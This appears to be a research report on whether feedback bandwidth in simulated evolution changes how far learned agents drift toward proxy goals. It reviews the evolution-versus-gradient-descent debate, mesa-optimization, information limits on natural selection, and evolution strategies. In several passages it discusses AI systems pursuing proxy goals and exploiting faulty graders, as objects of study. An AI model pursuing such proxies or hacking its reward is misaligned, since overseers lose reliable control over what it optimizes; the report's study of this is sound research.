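# Varying Feedback Bandwidth in Simulated Evolution to Test for Proxy Goals

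## The evolution argument and the claim about bandwidth

A simulation of evolution breeds artificial agents on a computer. A program scores each agent on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. The experimenter controls the feedback bandwidth, which is how much information about the task passes into the next generation, by choosing how detailed the scores are and how much random error they contain. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, disagree about whether human evolution is evidence about the goals that trained AI systems will have. Varying the feedback bandwidth might help resolve this disagreement.

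Natural selection and AI training are broadly similar in that both change a learner's internal makeup according to how successful its behaviour is. In natural selection, the makeup is a genome, and success is measured by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts both an individual's own reproduction and the copies of its genes that relatives pass on. In AI training, the makeup is a neural network's numerical weights, often billions of them. The usual training method, gradient descent, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

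A chain of bakeries can serve as an analogy for evolution. Every shop follows a manual. At the end of each year, the owner closes the least profitable shops and opens new ones, whose manuals are copied from the most profitable shops with a few lines changed at random. This yearly copying is the outer loop. The inner loop is the learning each baker does during the year, trying recipes and keeping those that do well by the manual's standard, such as the length of the morning queue. What the baker learns is lost when the baker leaves. The owner also faces a credit assignment problem, because the owner cannot tell from a shop's profit which of the manual's thousand lines were responsible for it. An accountant would solve this problem if they could work out how a slight change to each line would affect profit, and gradient descent does something like this for weights. The length of the queue is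 a proxy goal. It is in the manual because long queues used to go with high profit, but a baker who discovers that slow service lengthens the queue will serve slowly.

### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute build a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on this pattern. Their main example is sugar, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but selection gave them a liking for sweetness, not a desire for calories as such. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no calories. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them grew large once technology improved. An AI system trained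 to be helpful may likewise acquire a preference that only correlated with helpfulness during training, and act on it when it has more options.

In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the apparent counterexample that many people want children. They point out that people compete far harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would mean that parents care about children and family and that the genes are incidental. The example is hypothetical, but it isolates the right variable, which is whether people would follow the proxy or the objective when the two diverge.

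An earlier and more technical account is that of Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a learned model that itself searches for actions scoring well on some internal objective, and they write the relation between the two objectives as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

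Here θ is the set of parameters, π the learner's behaviour, O_base the outer objective and O_mesa the learner's own objective. The outer loop picks the parameters whose behaviour scores best. The learner's own objective appears only in the second expression, so any internal goal that yields the same behaviour on the training cases earns the same score. The paper's example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" work equally well as goals in those mazes, but only "reach a door" still works when the agent is placed among blue doors and red objects.

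Hubinger and colleagues also explain that an outer loop might select for proxies because working out what serves a distant objective takes effort. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain has an immediate reason to avoid stubbing its toe. They offer evolution as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny.

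### The objection from bandwidth

The AI researcher Quintin Pope, among others, has scrutinized the evolution argument. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes the forecast that AI systems will suddenly become far more general while the methods that kept them aligned stop working. The forecast relies on the example of rapid human progress, which Pope thinks had an unusual cause. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and selection then slightly shifts the mix of genes in the population. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Culture let people hand on some of what they had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster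 than genes.

Pope adds that no AI developer runs billions of inner steps, makes one outer adjustment and then deletes the learner. He also rejects the usual description of modern humans as trained in one environment and deployed in another, because a person born today learns from scratch in today's surroundings. In his view, ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs, so the difference in their behaviour is not an example of an already trained system going wrong in a new setting.

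The claim about feedback itself is clearest in the debate over *AI is easy to control*, an essay by Pope and Nora Belrose. In a comment under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Pope put the point as "whitebox optimization being better at controlling stuff than blackbox optimization". White-box here means that the training program can read and alter every weight, even if no human understands what the weights do. Belrose, commenting under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argued that the case applies wherever developers use white-box optimization to align a system, even if the system doesn't resemble today's language models. Natural selection has no such access. It acts on whole organisms through how many offspring they leave, and by common estimates it adds only a few bits to the genome per generation.

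Other differences support the same conclusion. Genes influence behaviour crudely and values even more indirectly, while gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. Selection has to choose among discrete variants, and sex is an inefficient way to combine useful genes from different individuals, whereas a training program averages corrections from many episodes into one model. Training can give feedback after a single episode, but evolution needs at least a generation. Developers who notice a fault can also add examples that target it the same week.

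One can accept every item on that list and still doubt the conclusion, because more frequent and more precise corrections are still corrections of behaviour, and the formula above applies to gradient descent as much as to selection. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue on this dispute, concedes that the two processes differ but says, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw."

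In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) asks why the inner process must be billions of times stronger than the outer one to cause trouble, when being stronger at the relevant things would seem to be enough. He also argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would take that as reassuring about AI, so the actual history must be at least some evidence for concern. Pope replied below the post that an observation supports a general tendency only if it would be less likely without one. He holds that evolution's two levels of learning made the human outcome close to certain whether or not any general tendency exists.

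Pope's rule of inference is sound, but to apply it he has to assume which feature of evolution caused humans to diverge from fitness. He names the two-level structure. In his earlier *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* he gives another cause, that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to attach rewards to. A third possible cause, based on the white-box argument, is poor feedback. All three were present in human evolution, and we cannot rerun history with one of them removed, but we can do so in a simulation.

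### What "bandwidth" can mean

Writers on both sides use the word "bandwidth", or the idea, for different quantities that can change independently. One is the number of bits in the signal. A pass or fail contains at most one bit, and a score with a thousand distinguishable levels contains at most about ten (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), or less if luck affects the score.

Bandwidth can also mean the number of bits that the parameters absorb. The bakery owner may know each shop's profit to the cent, but if the owner only keeps the better half and closes the rest, each shop's figure contributes at most one bit to next year's manuals. In this report, "feedback bandwidth" always means the amount of information about the outer objective that reaches the inherited parameters per generation or update.

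The number of parameters that receive their own correction is a matter of feedback density. It can be enormous even when the signal is tiny. Suppose a network with a billion weights learns from a photograph labelled "cat" or "not cat". Gradient descent produces a billion corrections, but they are all calculated from the photograph, the current weights and the label, and the label supplies at most one bit. The calculation uses the network's wiring to solve the credit assignment problem, but it adds no information about what the trainer wanted.

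The white-box argument is mainly about individual corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares are referring to absorbed bits when they write, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (another page of the companion), that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than selection encodes in a thousand generations. They also mention the size of the human genome, 3 billion bases or about 750 megabytes, which limits how much a genome can store, whatever the rate of learning. Pope's 1.2 billion is a separate quantity, the number of inner steps per outer step, which a simulation could raise or lower without changing the feedback. An experiment that only compared an evolutionary algorithm with gradient descent would change several of these quantities at once, so its result would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

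### Divergence and reward hacking

A learner can fail its designers in two ways, and bandwidth may affect them differently. In proxy-goal divergence, the signal rewards what the designers want but the learner pursues something else, like the baker who lengthens the queue even when that lowers profit. In reward hacking, the learner does what a faulty signal rewards. If the owner's profit figure ignores unpaid bills, for example, a shop can raise it by not paying its suppliers. Hubinger and colleagues call the first an inner alignment problem, a gap between the learner's objective and the outer objective. They place the second under outer alignment, which concerns the gap between the outer objective and what the designers intended.

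These two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. Within a few sentences, the AI Frontiers summary describes both an AI that drugs people so that they express happiness and one with a strange preference as remote from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. If the training signal was expressed approval, the first AI is scoring well on a bad signal, while the second is pursuing something other than the signal. Human evolution can illustrate only the second kind of failure, because natural selection has no designer whose intentions its measure of success could fail to capture.

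Evidence about reward hacking can therefore mislead us about goal divergence, and vice versa. A language model that exploits a careless grader may have goals that follow the grade closely, so the exploit doesn't show that its goals have drifted from the grade. A wider channel could plausibly reduce divergence while making reward hacking worse, since it would fit the learner more tightly to every flaw in the signal. A test of the bandwidth claim needs an outer objective that is correct by construction, so that any shortfall must come from the learner.

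### Four hypotheses

The claim to test is that less feedback bandwidth causes more proxy-goal divergence when other factors, including competence, are equal. For a given amount of training, a slower outer loop will produce less competent agents. Lower competence is not evidence of a different goal, so a fair comparison requires agents that do equally well on the training cases.

A rival hypothesis is that bandwidth affects only how long training takes, not the goals that result. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman groups gradient descent with evolution and distinguishes both from human learning. If the two processes are that closely related, low-bandwidth feedback might produce the same goals after more generations. The pessimists' reply to Pope is consistent with this hypothesis.

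A second rival explanation is that bandwidth can matter only when the goals sometimes lead to different actions in training. No amount of bandwidth will teach the maze agent to prefer doors to redness if every door is red, because there is nothing to correct. Hubinger and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later and the reward is for light. The delay before the reward is evidence that the light is what earns it. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light behave identically, so an outer loop that scores behaviour cannot distinguish them. Dog breeding loosely fits this explanation, because breeders select whole animals, as nature does, but choose the situations in which the animals have to behave well.

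The last rival hypothesis is that a narrow channel *reduces* divergence. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to it in *Deep Differences*. They argue that looking like a good friend helped our ancestors, and that genes for genuine friendship were a simple way to achieve this, since a genome has no room for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need of the simple solution. Measured against reproductive success, however, genuine friendship is itself a proxy goal, and the narrow genome produced a departure that people happen to be glad of. The example therefore supports the hypothesis only by analogy with a case where the outer objective is something like "be a friend" and pretence is the departure. Another companion page, *Human Values Are Contingent*, traces empathy partly to the reuse of one's own brain to model other brains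 of the same kind, a shortcut that has little to do with bandwidth.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from compression but expect the opposite effect. An inborn concern for one's genes would have required an inborn model of DNA, which takes a long description, while food and pain need only a short one because the senses detect them directly. So the direction of the effect may depend on whether the objective or the proxy has the shorter description, and a simulation can vary that as well.

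| Hypothesis | Divergence as bandwidth rises, if training cases never separate the goals | Divergence as bandwidth rises, if they sometimes do |
|---|---|---|
| Less bandwidth, more divergence | Falls | Falls |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Effect only when cases separate the goals | Unchanged | Falls |
| Opposite effect | Rises | Rises |

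## How many bits natural selection can pass per generation

Estimates of how much information natural selection can add to a genome range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation. One of the low estimates entered the AI safety debate through Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which gives a limit of one bit per generation for an entire mammalian gene pool. An addendum to the post reports that simulations did not match this limit. The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about population size, sexual reproduction and what counts as information. Anyone who simulates evolution must also decide these three things, and so sets the feedback bandwidth, perhaps unintentionally.

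### Three early estimates

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made the first of these estimates in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), which defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic makeup would occur by chance. Suppose that one individual in 1,024 carries a certain allele, or version of a gene, and that selection spreads it until every individual has it, which is called fixation. An individual picked at random from the original population had a 1 in 1,024 chance of carrying the allele, so fixing it adds log2(1,024) = 10 bits.

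Kimura connected this definition to an earlier result by J. B. S. Haldane. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts, Haldane had shown that fixing an allele takes the same number of selective deaths however strong the selection is, and Kimura pointed out that this cost is exactly the information gained. A short calculation shows why. Let the allele have frequency p and a small advantage s in a very large population. Its frequency rises by about sp(1 − p) per generation, and about s(1 − p) of the population dies for lack of it. Adding up the deaths from the starting frequency p₀ until fixation gives

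$$\int s(1-p)\,dt=\int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p}=\ln\frac{1}{p_0}.$$

The advantage s cancels, leaving the information in natural-logarithm units, so information accumulates in proportion to the deaths per generation. Kimura put these deaths at 0.199 on the natural-logarithm scale, or about 0.29 bits per generation, and estimated that animals had gained around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. The rounder figure of one bit per generation is a maximum for a population that can double every generation.

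Robert Worden derived a more general limit in 1995 and restates it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If each mating pair has b offspring, the long-run gain is at most about log2(b/2) bits per generation. In a stable population, two of the b offspring survive on average, so a favoured type can multiply its share by at most b/2 each generation. The limit is about one bit per generation with four offspring per pair and three bits with sixteen.

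Worden counts information in the phenotype, meaning an organism's observable traits, and his measure rises as a species becomes more uniform. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the spread of its body weights halves. The limit covers all traits together, so he expects less than one bit per generation for the brain. He concedes that his 1995 mathematics was not rigorous, and he accepts that evolution could briefly exceed the limit. For example, descendants of moles could regain eyes within a few generations if the genes for building eyes had survived unused.

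The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, which Worden describes in detail, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. If the variation comes from recombination, which mixes two parents' genomes, the gain is on the order of √G bits.

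The square root comes from the spread of fitness. Random genomes have G/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the worse half of a bell curve raises its mean by about 0.8 standard deviations, which here is 0.4√G. Each child then inherits a new mix of bits from two parents, which restores much of the spread, so the next round of selection can raise the mean by a similar amount. Without recombination, the offspring are near-copies of single parents, the best lineage soon takes over, and further gains depend on new mutations. Worden puts the human genome at around 10⁸ bits, for which √G is 10,000.

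### Worden's objection to MacKay

Worden's main objection is that fitness is not a sum. How a protein folds depends on how its amino acids fit together, so exchanging a good bit in one place for a good bit elsewhere won't necessarily preserve the protein's function. In a chain of chemical reactions, every enzyme has to work, which makes fitness "at the very least a multiplicative function" of the genes involved. An eye or a brain has many more parts that must match. Worden adds that bad alleles should vastly outnumber good ones, so evolution also needs time to find the good ones. He also argues that only a privileged observer could tell which of MacKay's bits are good.

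The point about multiplication weakens MacKay's result less than Worden suggests. When the fitter half survives, only the ranking matters, and a product of positive numbers ranks organisms in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. The result therefore still holds if each good allele raises fitness by the same percentage. It fails if a single fault reduces fitness to zero, or if an allele helps in one genome and harms in another, a kind of interaction called epistasis.

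How common such interactions are depends on the kind of trait under selection. Worden's examples concern how new proteins and organs are built. But selection also acts on traits that many genes each influence slightly, and Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that genome-wide studies find such traits to be common. A simulation does have a privileged observer, because the experimenter wrote the fitness function.

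Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of four bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right variant by chance, and the variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages together take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to make a variant spread faster.

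But sex could speed up the whole process, though not the spread of any single variant, because variants that arose in different individuals can spread at the same time and end up in the same descendants. If the ten improvements worked independently, they could all spread during the same 130 generations, at about 0.3 bits per generation. Worden's figure would still hold if each improvement was useless without the previous one.

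### Evolution with and without selection

Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't require fitness to be additive. They define information by comparing evolution under selection with a neutral control. The control has the same mutation and the same drift (random change in a finite population), but every individual is equally likely to become a parent. Let ψ(u) be the probability of an outcome u with selection and φ(u) its probability without. The information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

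$$D(U)=\sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}.$$

D is zero if selection makes no difference, and 2 bits if selection guarantees one particular base at a DNA position where all four would otherwise be equally likely. Selection that only raises the chance of the better of two alleles from 50% to 60% adds 0.029 bits, but the same change at a thousand independent positions adds up to 29 bits.

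The control removes a weakness in Worden's measure. Drift alone will eventually leave a small population with a single eye colour, and his measure would count this as a gain of one bit even if eye colour had no effect on survival. Under Hledík and colleagues' definition, that population has gained nothing, because the neutral runs produce the same outcome just as often.

The outcome u can be the makeup of the whole population, the genotype (genetic makeup) of one randomly chosen member, or that member's phenotype. Population-level information is at least as large as genotype-level information, which is at least as large as phenotype-level information, so an upper limit on the first also applies to the other two.

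### The cost of selection and the general bound

Selection acts by changing who becomes a parent. Suppose that genotype g makes up a fraction x_g of the population and has relative fitness w_g, its expected number of offspring divided by the population average. The next parent is of type g with probability x_g under neutrality and x_g w_g under selection. Hledík and colleagues define the cost of selection C as the divergence between these two distributions:

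$$C=\sum_g x_g\,w_g\log_2 w_g.$$

C is the information in one choice of a parent. It is zero when all genotypes have equal fitness. Chance differences in survival do not raise C, because w_g is an expected value.

The step from one choice to a whole generation is short. A population of N individuals requires kN choices of parent, where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. Given the current population, these choices are independent, so their divergences add up to kNC. Mutation and the mixing of genes follow the same rules with and without selection and cannot increase the total. Whatever information the population already had can carry over, but the gain cannot exceed what selection put in:

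$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,\langle C\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the states the population might be in.

For example, if the fitter half of 100 asexual individuals supplies all the parents, that half has relative fitness 2 and the other half has 0. The fitter half contributes ½ × 2 × log2(2) = 1 to C and the other half contributes nothing, so C is 1 bit, the same as the bakery owner's one bit per shop. Over 100 choices of parent, the population-level bound is 100 bits per generation. A sexual population of the same size, with selection on both parents, would have a bound of 200 bits.

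Hledík and colleagues show that C cannot exceed the logarithm of the highest relative fitness in the population. If that fitness is at most b/2, then C is at most log2(b/2). This is Worden's limit on the gain of the whole species, but in the general bound it limits the information in a single choice of parent, and the species makes kN such choices.

The bound also limits MacKay's model, in which the fitter half of the population survives. C is again 1 bit, so a sexual population of N individuals can gain at most 2N bits per generation. With a genome of G = 10⁸ bits, a gain of 0.4√G, or 4,000 bits, would need at least 2,000 individuals.

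### Why strong selection falls far short of the bound

Suppose that the two halves of the asexual population differ in only one gene, with allele A in the fitter half. After one generation of selection, everyone carries A. In the neutral control, the probability that 100 random choices all land on A is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the population-level information after that generation is 100 bits. Without new mutations, however, drift eventually fixes one allele in the neutral population too, and half the time it is A. Selection's only lasting effect is to raise A's chance of fixation from 50% to 100%, which is worth one bit, and the other 99 bits come from fixing A in a single generation.

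Early deterministic models always produced this result because they treated the population as so large that chance played no part. In such a population, an allele with any advantage is sure to spread. As Kimura found, the information gained equals the selective deaths summed over the generations this takes, with no factor of N. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden found such strict limits.

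In a finite population, selection is weaker than drift when Ns is below roughly 1, where N is the population size and s is the selection coefficient, the relative advantage of one allele over another. When Ns is far below 1, an allele's fate depends mostly on chance, and selection only slightly shifts the odds. Selection then adds very little information per allele, but almost none of its cost goes into speeding up changes in allele frequency, so the population can gain up to N bits for each bit of cost.

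Selection also has to pay to keep what it has gained, since mutation continually damages good genes. Once losses balance gains, D stops rising but C stays above zero, so the bound permits an increase that never comes. For a single gene with two alleles and mutation rate μ, Hledík and colleagues calculated how much information selection can maintain per unit of cost. Strong selection maintains about ln(2)/μ bits, and weak selection about

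$$\frac{N}{\mu(1+4N\mu)}.$$

With 100 individuals and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, these formulas give about 7,000 bits per unit of cost, compared with about 960,000 when selection is weak, which makes weak selection nearly 140 times as efficient.

### Eighty-eight bits in forty individuals

One weakly selected gene has little effect on an organism, so Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 loci (positions in the genome) each. Each locus could hold a good or a bad allele, and every good allele multiplied fitness by 1.01, which made Ns equal to 0.4. Each child had two parents, chosen with a bias toward higher fitness, and inherited each locus from either one at random. Each allele flipped between good and bad with probability 0.0005 per generation. Individuals began with about 500 good alleles each. The researchers let the population settle for 5,000 generations, then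 recorded the number of good alleles for another 200,000.

Selection maintained 88.0 bits of information in that number while using only 0.0012 bits per generation. Each locus held about 0.088 bits, equivalent to a 67% chance of the good allele instead of 50%. Selection would be hard to detect at any one locus, but a typical individual had roughly 670 good alleles, more than ten standard deviations above what neutral evolution would produce. The ratio of bits maintained to bits used per generation was about 71,000, close to the 74,000 that the weak-selection formula predicts.

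The 88 bits are the total information that selection maintained, not the amount it added each generation. At the measured cost, the general bound on new information is 2 × 40 × 0.0012, or about 0.1 bits per generation. The population could hold far more than one bit because it had many generations to accumulate information and needed little selection to preserve it.

This efficiency depended on recombination. In a larger version with 10,000 loci, populations without recombination maintained less information at every value of C. Very strong selection hurt even recombining populations. Once C reached about 0.1 bits, good alleles began to rise or fall with whatever other alleles shared their genomes. The most extreme selection removed useful variation altogether, and those populations held less information than populations under moderate selection.

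All the loci in this simulation contributed independently to fitness, as in MacKay's model once one takes logarithms, so the simulation shows that the high figures are attainable when Worden's objection doesn't apply. It is still an open question how much information a genome with strong epistasis could hold under the same amount of selection.

### Why counting selected sites can mislead

A simpler way to estimate the information in a genome is to count the sites where a mutation would reduce fitness and assign two bits to each. At least 7% of the human genome consists of such sites, which would give about 49 megabytes. Peck and Waxman (2025) show in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* that this method can fail badly when genes interact.

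This estimate uses the NK model, a standard model of epistasis. A population starts with one random genome and adopts beneficial mutations one after another until no single change would help. If the sites in a bacterium's 5-million-site genome don't interact, about three quarters of them change and the population reaches the best possible genome. It is then fair to count two bits per site, or 10 million bits in total.

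If every site interacts with every other, evolution gets stuck after only about 17 beneficial mutations, at a genome where any single further mutation would be harmful but which is usually far from the best. Selection has altered about one site in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is still random. The counting method again gives 10 million bits, because it counts every site that selection now protects, including those that selection never altered.

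Peck and Waxman's alternative starts from a list of every possible type of organism. Imagine giving each type a binary label, with the shortest labels going to the fittest types. Their measure, reproductive information, is the number of digits this saves in describing the organism that actually evolved, compared with handing out the labels at random. They prove that it is always within 4 bits of

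$$\log_2\frac{\Omega}{Q},$$

where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number that are at least as fit as the one observed.

In the fully interacting case, the final genome is fitter than all 15 million genomes that differ from it at one site. Because fitness values in that model are otherwise unrelated, it probably ranks in about the top one in 15 million, which is about 24 bits. A neutral control would give a similar figure for random starting genomes, since about one in 15 million is fitter than every genome that differs from it at one site.

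Peck and Waxman acknowledge that their measure may be impractical for whole genomes, because it requires the fitness of a huge number of alternatives. They suggest using short sequences or phenotypes instead. In a simulation, an experimenter can score random genomes and count how many match the evolved genome's score, but a sample of a million can't measure much beyond 20 bits. For larger amounts, the experimenter can run a neutral control and compare the distribution of one trait, as Hledík and colleagues did. This gives a lower limit on the information in the genome.

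### What "a few bits" gets right

The low figure describes a single choice of parent well. For a pair with eight offspring, C can't exceed 2 bits, and most real differences in expected fitness are much smaller than that limit allows. "A few bits" also fits the lasting gain from strong selection on one gene, and a whole population's gain in MacKay's model without recombination.

This limit does not apply to sexual species in general. Hledík and colleagues calculate a bound of 600 bits per generation for a population with an effective size of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify 10% of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions would have reversed earlier adaptations. The actual rate in human evolution could be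 anywhere below the bound.

That uncertainty weakens some conclusions about the human mind. Worden allows a tenth of a bit per generation for brain design, or at most 10 million bits over 100 million generations of animal evolution. Because the human brain began expanding only about 2 million years ago, he infers that at most a few percent of its design is new and that language must have developed mainly from older abilities. He may be right about language, but the general bound is too loose to establish his conclusion.

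In an experiment on proxy goals, population size is one way to set the bandwidth. Doubling the number of simulated agents doubles the maximum gain per generation, even if the scoring stays the same. Selection strength is a less reliable setting. Allowing only the top few agents to breed raises C and therefore the bound, but it also destroys variation. Hledík and colleagues note that selection beyond an optimal strength reduces the long-term response, so an experimenter who tightened selection to increase bandwidth could end up with less information in the genomes.

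A count of bits also does not show which goal selection produced. The neutral control detects every effect of selection, whether a concern for calories or a taste for sweetness. Two populations could hold 88 bits each and pursue different goals, so an experiment needs a separate test of what the agents do when the goals conflict.

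## What a single score tells an optimizer compared with a gradient

The white-box argument contrasts natural selection with gradient descent. An evolution strategy (ES) gets only one score per candidate as feedback, as in natural selection, but it changes every weight at every step, as gradient descent does. Comparing the update rules of ES and gradient descent shows which of these features brings in information about the task.

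### Two ways to change every weight

Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent applied to a score instead of an error, uses the update

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\nabla R(\theta_t).$$

Here θ is the list of the network's d weights, R(θ) is its score on the task, and α sets the step size. The gradient ∇R is a list of d slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the score would rise if that weight alone increased. The training program finds the slopes by running the network on some examples, then working backward through the calculation with the chain rule. This backward pass produces all d slopes at once and takes roughly twice the computation of running the network forward.

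Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, gave already trained language models of up to eight billion weights further training, known as fine-tuning, without computing any slopes. Their ES update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad Z_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

The program makes N copies of the network and adds a random vector σεᵢ to the weights of copy i, drawing a separate number from a bell curve for each weight. The constant σ keeps these changes small. Each copy attempts the task and gets a score Rᵢ. The program subtracts the average score from Rᵢ and divides by the standard deviation to get Zᵢ, which is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the rest. It then multiplies each copy's random vector by its Zᵢ, averages the results and moves the original weights in that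 direction.

Suppose three copies score 50%, 53% and 56%, which gives Z values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the random draws for one weight were 0.4, −1.1 and 0.9, that weight changes by α times (−1.22 × 0.4 + 0 + 1.22 × 0.9)/3, or about 0.2α. The weight goes up because its value was higher in the best copy than in the worst, which may have been a coincidence.

Every weight gets its own correction, but the corrections contain very little information about the task. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues store only each copy's random seed, a number from which the computer can regenerate the whole random vector. Anyone with the old weights, the 30 seeds and the 30 scores could therefore reproduce the new values of billions of weights. The seeds are unrelated to the task, so any information about the task in the update must come from the 30 scores.

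### How closely the update follows the gradient

The accuracy of an ES update is easiest to work out when the score is a linear function of the weights, so that the gradient g is the same everywhere. Each random vector εᵢ has a part along the gradient, of length uᵢ, and a part at right angles to it, in the other d − 1 directions. Only the part along the gradient affects the score, and it changes the original network's score by σ‖g‖uᵢ. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels σ‖g‖, so Zᵢ is approximately uᵢ.

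Along the gradient, the update is then α times the average of uᵢ², which is about 1. Copies that moved uphill have positive Z and copies that moved downhill have negative Z, so they all push the weights uphill. In each of the other directions, the sum multiplies uᵢ by an unrelated random number. These products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a variance of 1/N, or (d − 1)/N over all the directions together. The squared cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is the share of the update's squared length that lies along the gradient:

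$$\cos^2\approx\frac{1}{1+(d-1)/N}\approx\frac{N}{N+d}.$$

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) derives a more exact formula, which reduces to (N + 2)/(N + d + 1) when the scores have no noise.

With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the squared cosine between the update and the gradient is about 4 in a billion, which puts them 89.996 degrees apart. For every unit the weights move in the direction of improvement, they move about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*). It would take about 7 billion copies to raise the squared cosine to one half.

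A better formula for combining the scores wouldn't help much. An exact score of a linear function gives its slope in one direction, and 30 random directions in d dimensions capture on average 30/d of the gradient's squared length. The backward pass avoids this limit by using the network's connections to calculate the slopes in all d dimensions.

### Why 30 scores can be enough

Real scores are not linear, and sideways movement can do harm where the score curves downward. If noise is low and curvature has little effect on how the copies compare, Dailey and colleagues' model of the expected improvement simplifies to

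$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R]\approx\alpha\|g\|-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q).$$

The gain α‖g‖ comes from the small movement along the gradient. The penalty comes from sideways movement, and tr(Q) adds up the downward curvature over all d directions. The population size N appears only in the penalty, so once there are enough copies to make the penalty small, more copies add little.

If training succeeds with 30 copies, the total curvature must therefore be small relative to the slope. The most likely explanation is that the score is nearly flat in almost all of the 7 billion directions. If the effective dimension, the number of directions that noticeably affect the score, were 100, the squared cosine within those directions would be about 30/130, or 0.23, an angle of about 61 degrees. Hoy and colleagues found support for this explanation in a model with 4 billion weights. It drifted 87 units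 over 100 updates, the distance their formula gives for a random walk across a flat landscape.

The effective dimension may be low only because the models had already learned so much. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), training a language model from scratch with ES requires large populations. *Hyper-ES* (2026) proposes lowering the dimension deliberately by confining the search to a small space built from directions that reduce the error.

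The flat directions could matter a great deal for proxy goals, because a direction that is flat on the training task may not be flat in other situations. ES moves the weights far along such directions at random, while exact gradient ascent does not move the weights along them at all. Two models could therefore earn the same training score but behave differently elsewhere, although this argument does not show that the difference would be a proxy goal.

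ES also uses scores more efficiently than simple survival of the fittest. Random vectors in billions of dimensions have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount, and subtracting the average removes this shared loss. Dailey and colleagues explain that an update can therefore improve the network even when every copy does worse than the original. A rule that accepted a copy only if it beat the original would stall there.

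### How many bits the scores can contain

If an outer loop keeps the best 15 of 30 candidates and ignores everything else, there are about 155 million possible choices, so the selection conveys at most log2(155 million), or 27 bits. A full ranking of 30 candidates has 30! possible orders, which is 108 bits. ES also uses the gaps between scores. If each score is the number of correct answers out of 800, it has 801 possible values, and 30 exact scores contain at most 289 bits. These figures are all upper limits, because partly predictable outcomes convey less.

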